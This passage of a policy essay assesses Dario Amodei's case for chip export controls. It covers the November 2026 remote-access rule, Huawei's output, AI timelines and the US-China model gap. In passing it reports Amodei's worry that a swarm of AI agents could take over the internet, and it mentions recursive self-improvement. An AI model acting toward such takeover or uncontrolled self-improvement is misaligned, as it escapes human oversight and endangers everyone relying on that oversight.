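| H200-class chips requested for China | 3.4 million | $68 billion |

Only the last row reaches the millions that Amodei had in mind. The routes that came closest to it were legal.

### The November 2026 rule

The government moved against overseas rental after a long internal fight. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Caputo and Curi (2026) cite sources who say that Trump approved action on chip sales three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it. The rule came out in mid-November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council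 had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. News reports differ on the timing. TechSpot reports that the rule applied immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days, which is the grace period for those data centres.

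The rule has two main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers later.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

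According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would come to 2.7 times the limit. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit.

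On paper, the rule covers training runs far smaller than the ones Amodei worries about. But the Bureau reviews licence applications case by case, as it does for the H200, so the rule's effect depends heavily on which ones officials approve. Data centres that sell only recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, which gives operators a reason to describe their customers' work that way. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of existing data centres contestable. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary, which leaves the H200 policy in place.

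### Can China make its own?

Almost two years after the essay, forecasts for 2026 and 2027 support Amodei's view that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from his own company, cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans. By that analysis, Huawei's output would have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

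Huawei's share can fall even as it makes more chips. For example, its share would halve if its output doubled while Nvidia's quadrupled. The comparison leaves out other Chinese manufacturers and, on the American side, the chips that Google and Amazon make. It is also a forecast of production based on company plans.

The share is also a poor guide to whether China can reach millions of chips. At 4%, Huawei would produce the equivalent of a million Hopper chips in 2026 if Nvidia produced the equivalent of 25 million. Nvidia could do that with far fewer than 25 million actual chips, because one Blackwell chip has more than twice the computing power of a Hopper. Huawei could therefore be far behind Nvidia and still supply a large part of the computing power in Amodei's estimate. But that computing power would be spread over many Chinese companies, and Amodei's estimate may well be of what a single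 company needs.

Anthropic says the shortage exists mainly because China has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also said that a lack of computing power is holding them back. These accounts fit Amodei's prediction, in a footnote to the essay, that the gap between DeepSeek's chip supply and that of US companies would "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters.

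Chinese industry leaders have been more optimistic about chip production. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries. Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS advised taking this seriously. But the target covers the whole supply chain, so meeting it would be only weak evidence that China could make the most advanced AI chips, which are the hardest to produce.

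### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics object that the controls could defeat their own purpose. Brookings had suggested that the controls push Chinese engineers towards more efficient AI. It added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales while doing little for US leadership. The controls could also speed up Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which then has more money and customers to help it improve. Huang made a similar argument to Trump, saying that American companies could hold back their Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. Nvidia would have profited from those sales, and Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

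Anthropic replies that China was set on making its own chips years before the controls, when the government launched its Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip investment fund. Despite that funding, Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency.

The reply shows that Beijing would have supported its chip industry anyway, but the controls may still have sped up that effort, since a government can pursue a long-standing goal harder under pressure. The H200 episode is more useful evidence. When the US offered China this much better chip, Beijing held back approvals. If it did so to protect demand for Chinese chips, which seems likely, selling American chips is not a dependable way to keep China from building its own.

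In response to the worry about more efficient algorithms, Anthropic argues that companies need computing power to discover them, because they have to run many experiments. A company with more chips can therefore find more improvements and gain more from each one. This is plausible and agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some improvements save more computing power at larger scales. But DeepSeek developed valuable methods with fewer chips than its American rivals, so a shortage of chips does not prevent such discoveries.

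CSIS takes a position between Amodei and the critics. It concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects the failures of the early controls, especially the year in which Nvidia could sell the H800. Amodei denies that DeepSeek's performance means the controls failed. CSIS still thinks controls can help the US, provided the US prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia. It expects both to be extremely difficult and says controls can at best slow China down.

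Amodei's argument might hold even if export controls only delay China. If powerful AI arrives in 2026–2027 and the first countries to have it can use it to extend their lead, a delay of a few years could be decisive. The same controls would achieve much less if powerful AI arrives much later, because China would have more time to build its own chip industry.

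## Is powerful AI arriving in 2026–2027, and would one side hold it alone?

Export controls that only delay China matter most if powerful AI arrives soon. Amodei thought it would "most likely" arrive in 2026–2027, and about 13 months of that period remain. He and his company have revisited the date several times since, and their newer estimates are somewhat later and less definite than the first.

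### How the date has moved

In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". The company uses "transformative AI" to mean the same level of ability as Amodei's country of geniuses. A month later Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

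Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked why the date had moved from 2026 to 2028 in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He jokes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task, is "always two years away from being two years away", and recalls hearing since 2017 that it was two years off.

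Anthropic's paper is weak evidence for this charge, because AI that arrives in 2027 will also have arrived by 2028. Amodei's June statement is a better test. When he wrote the original essay, the middle of his window was 23 months away. By June 2026 that date was only six or seven months away, but the middle of his new window was about 18 months away. His expected date had therefore slipped by almost a year in less than a year and a half, which is closer to Ding's pattern than to a stable forecast. Still, the two windows overlap in the second half of 2027, and both statements are rough.

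His statements since then don't suggest a further delay. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and he asked the industry to slow down. His latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits.

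A slowdown would make the forecast harder to judge. Amodei hopes it could add "an extra year or two" before models become critically powerful. If governments adopted his plan and powerful AI arrived in 2029, he could reasonably attribute the delay to the plan.

### How close are current systems?

Amodei's definition requires AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. In some fields, the best models of late 2026 easily surpass almost all humans. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Models also do well at deciding which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude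 Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts.

"Almost all things" is the harder part of Amodei's prediction to meet. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

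These scores compare AI with specialists. Hardly any single person could match professionals on 41% of projects from so many trades, so the index may understate how close the models are to Amodei's "almost all humans" standard, read literally. But his argument about military and scientific power depends on having a country of geniuses, and a system that fails most freelance projects isn't one yet. Although powerful AI in that sense had not arrived by December 2026, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months makes 2027 a reasonable guess.

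### Would parity favour China?

Amodei fears a bipolar world because he expects China, with its large industrial base, to make better military use of equally good AI. Anthropic adds that such abilities "will not diffuse slowly" and that a government could deploy a new model's military abilities within weeks. As evidence of China's intentions, Anthropic points out that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

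Ding disagrees about both the speed and the country. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* he studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. He expects AI to need similar reorganisation. His example is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. They also had to change their jobs to designing environments and feedback loops for the agents, and an army or a national economy would have far more to reorganise.

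Ding also finds that China is worse than the US at spreading new technology. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, he concludes that China lags well behind the US in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry.

If Ding is right that AI will take ten years or more to affect national power, a short American lead in models would matter much less, even if powerful AI arrives on Amodei's schedule.

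One reader commented under Ding's article that Ding doesn't take seriously the prospect of massive improvement on a short timeline and that, apart from one sentence, he dismisses recursive self-improvement. The reader has a point, because a capable AI agent, unlike electricity, can do much of the work of installing and adapting the technology. Amodei's account of what has happened since the summer of 2026 also weakens the historical comparison. But even if laboratory progress speeds up, militaries still have to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and test weapons. Ding's evidence on cloud computing bears only indirectly on military AI, but it does put the burden of proof on Amodei, who gives no evidence that China would make better use of equal technology.

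In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what leading in AI would mean. The US could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In his view, a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other, for example through a cyberattack that the victim can't detect. He adds that drones need minerals, components, energy and trained engineers as well as AI. But this last point partly supports Amodei, who named China's industrial base as a reason to fear parity.

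Anthropic has moved closer to this view since 2025. It now writes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. In that case, keeping the best models from China would not be enough to secure the "commanding and long-lasting lead" that Amodei described.

### Would an American lead last?

Amodei wrote only that there was "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips could find better algorithms, use the resulting models to do more of its research, and so extend its lead. Anthropic thinks the US could secure a lead of 12–24 months if it stopped the smuggling and offshore rental of chips and the copying of American models.

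The advantage such a lead would give depends on how fast AI improves. In June Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Even the lead Anthropic hopes for is shorter than three years.

Amodei's November essay also proposes, as one of five principles, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process that could make a lead permanent. In September he had argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. American companies would then use up their lead, mainly to buy time for safety work.

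Amodei has long held this view. In February 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, asked him how he could support export controls after warning for years about a race. He answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a race between equally matched countries. Anthropic's 2026 paper gives the reasoning, which is that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable American lead would relieve that pressure.

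Critics doubt this from several directions:

- Ding is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer AI. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which, under some conditions, adding more competitors reduces the danger. He also expects tighter chip controls to make cooperation with China on safety harder.
- Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead could look to Beijing like a closing window. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, according to which Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.
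- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe needs many years of slower development. The US lead is "nowhere near that long", so he considers an agreement with China likely to be necessary.

Lifland's objection is the strongest, because it accepts Amodei's view of the danger. A lead of a few months may let a company test one model more carefully, but it is too short to provide the one or two extra years that Amodei himself wants. Amodei includes global coordination as the third step of his plan, but Lifland complains that the November essay hardly mentions it.

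### Are there only two outcomes?

The argument so far assumes that either the US and its allies hold powerful AI alone or China has it too. Leaving aside the case where China leads alone, that covers nearly every possibility. The problem lies in the consequences Amodei and Anthropic attach to each case. In Anthropic's version, a close contest leads to authoritarian governments shaping the rules for AI.

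Ding calls this a false choice. He doubts that Chinese success in AI would entrench repression around the world, pointing out that the spread of the internet failed to bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. He also denies that AI comes in purely American and purely Chinese versions. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and earlier offered a version of R1 trained further to remove censorship.

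A negotiated outcome is also possible. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the US to use the threat of throttling to persuade China to accept a mutual deal on the pace of development. Both countries could then have strong AI without racing.

China's reaction to *We Must Pace the Frontier* shows how difficult that would be. Amodei had asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.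 The state-run *Global Times* described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the problem more neutrally, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if the US restricts China's access to chips and also wants its help on safety.

The two governments can evidently agree on small measures while chip controls are in place. By the end of November the White House had taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. A mutual slowdown would require much more of both governments, including a way for each to check that the other was complying.

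### The charge of commercial interest

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the same debate that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. American critics also raise the company's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it, preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Ding adds that many of the experts who could criticise Anthropic's views on China now work for the company or hope to.

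Amodei supports some rules that would cost his company money. In June he called for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models and for a government power to block their release, and both would apply to Claude. Chip controls, by contrast, burden Anthropic's Chinese competitors and place almost no burden on Anthropic, so his conviction is poor evidence that the controls are needed. Chinese officials have an equally obvious interest in calling them unfair. These interests don't make either side's arguments false, and most of the disputed claims can be checked against the gap between the two countries' models.

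### Which world does December 2026 resemble?

Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap for cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). In January 2025, Amodei had placed DeepSeek's V3 seven to ten months behind American models.

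The three numbers come from different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed. They also leave out models that companies haven't released publicly. Anthropic gave its powerful Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so comparing public models can understate the American lead. The comparison can also overstate that lead, since Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private.

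Even so, the gap counts against Amodei's prediction that several companies would be able to produce good reasoning models only for a short time. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the US and one in China, DeepSeek, could make models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek would need far more chips to stay there. Almost two years later, a different Chinese company, Moonshot, is a few months behind the frontier with a model that anyone can download.

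Although the gap in models is small, the gap in chips is large. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls.

A rough calculation makes the contrast less puzzling. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, in line with the estimates used earlier for V3. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 15-fold a year. A model that is *t* months behind has 15^(t/12) times less of it:

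| Comparison | Gap | Difference in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and US models (Amodei, January 2025) | 7–10 months | 5–10x |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months | 4–5x |
| Best Chinese open-weight and best closed models (Raschka, December 2026) | 3 months | 2x |
| Lead that Anthropic hopes for | 12–24 months | 15–225x |

By the same formula, 11 times less compute would put China about 11 months behind, if both sides had equally good algorithms and used their chips in the same way. The frontier moves so fast that even a severe chip shortage sets a country back by less than a year. The actual gap is three to seven months, and the difference, equivalent to a factor of about two to six in effective compute, needs explaining. The true factor is probably smaller, because the 11x estimate assumes stricter controls than those in force.

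Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies evade the controls, through the smuggling and offshore rental already described, and copy American models. It accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude and other models and training their own models on those answers, a method called distillation. A former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, called distillation a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data pipelines. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, according to ABC News. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Ding doubts that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, is the right company to complain,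 though that doesn't affect whether the copying happened.

The other explanation, which Amodei gave for DeepSeek's success in 2025, is that Chinese engineers are very good. Anthropic still describes the talent as world-class, but now says it can't make up for the shortage of compute. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem had never been money but chip bans. He also said the restrictions meant Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital as a second constraint, particularly for start-ups.

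Talent, distillation and rented chips could together explain a factor of two to six, but nobody outside the companies has the data to tell how much each contributed. If distillation accounts for much of it, chip controls can't determine which of the two worlds comes about, as Amodei claimed they could in 2025, when he took no position on reports of distillation. A company that sells access to its best model also gives its rivals a chance to distill it. Anthropic answers that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute, so fewer chips would hinder it too. But in its paper Anthropic now asks for measures against distillation as well as chip controls, and by the formula above even an 11x advantage in compute would give a lead of just under 12 months.

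The world of December 2026 resembles Anthropic's second scenario in AI models, with Chinese companies "only a few months behind", but is closer to the first scenario in chips. Amodei's two worlds begin only when powerful AI exists, so the US could still build it first and, at the current gap, be the only country with it for months.
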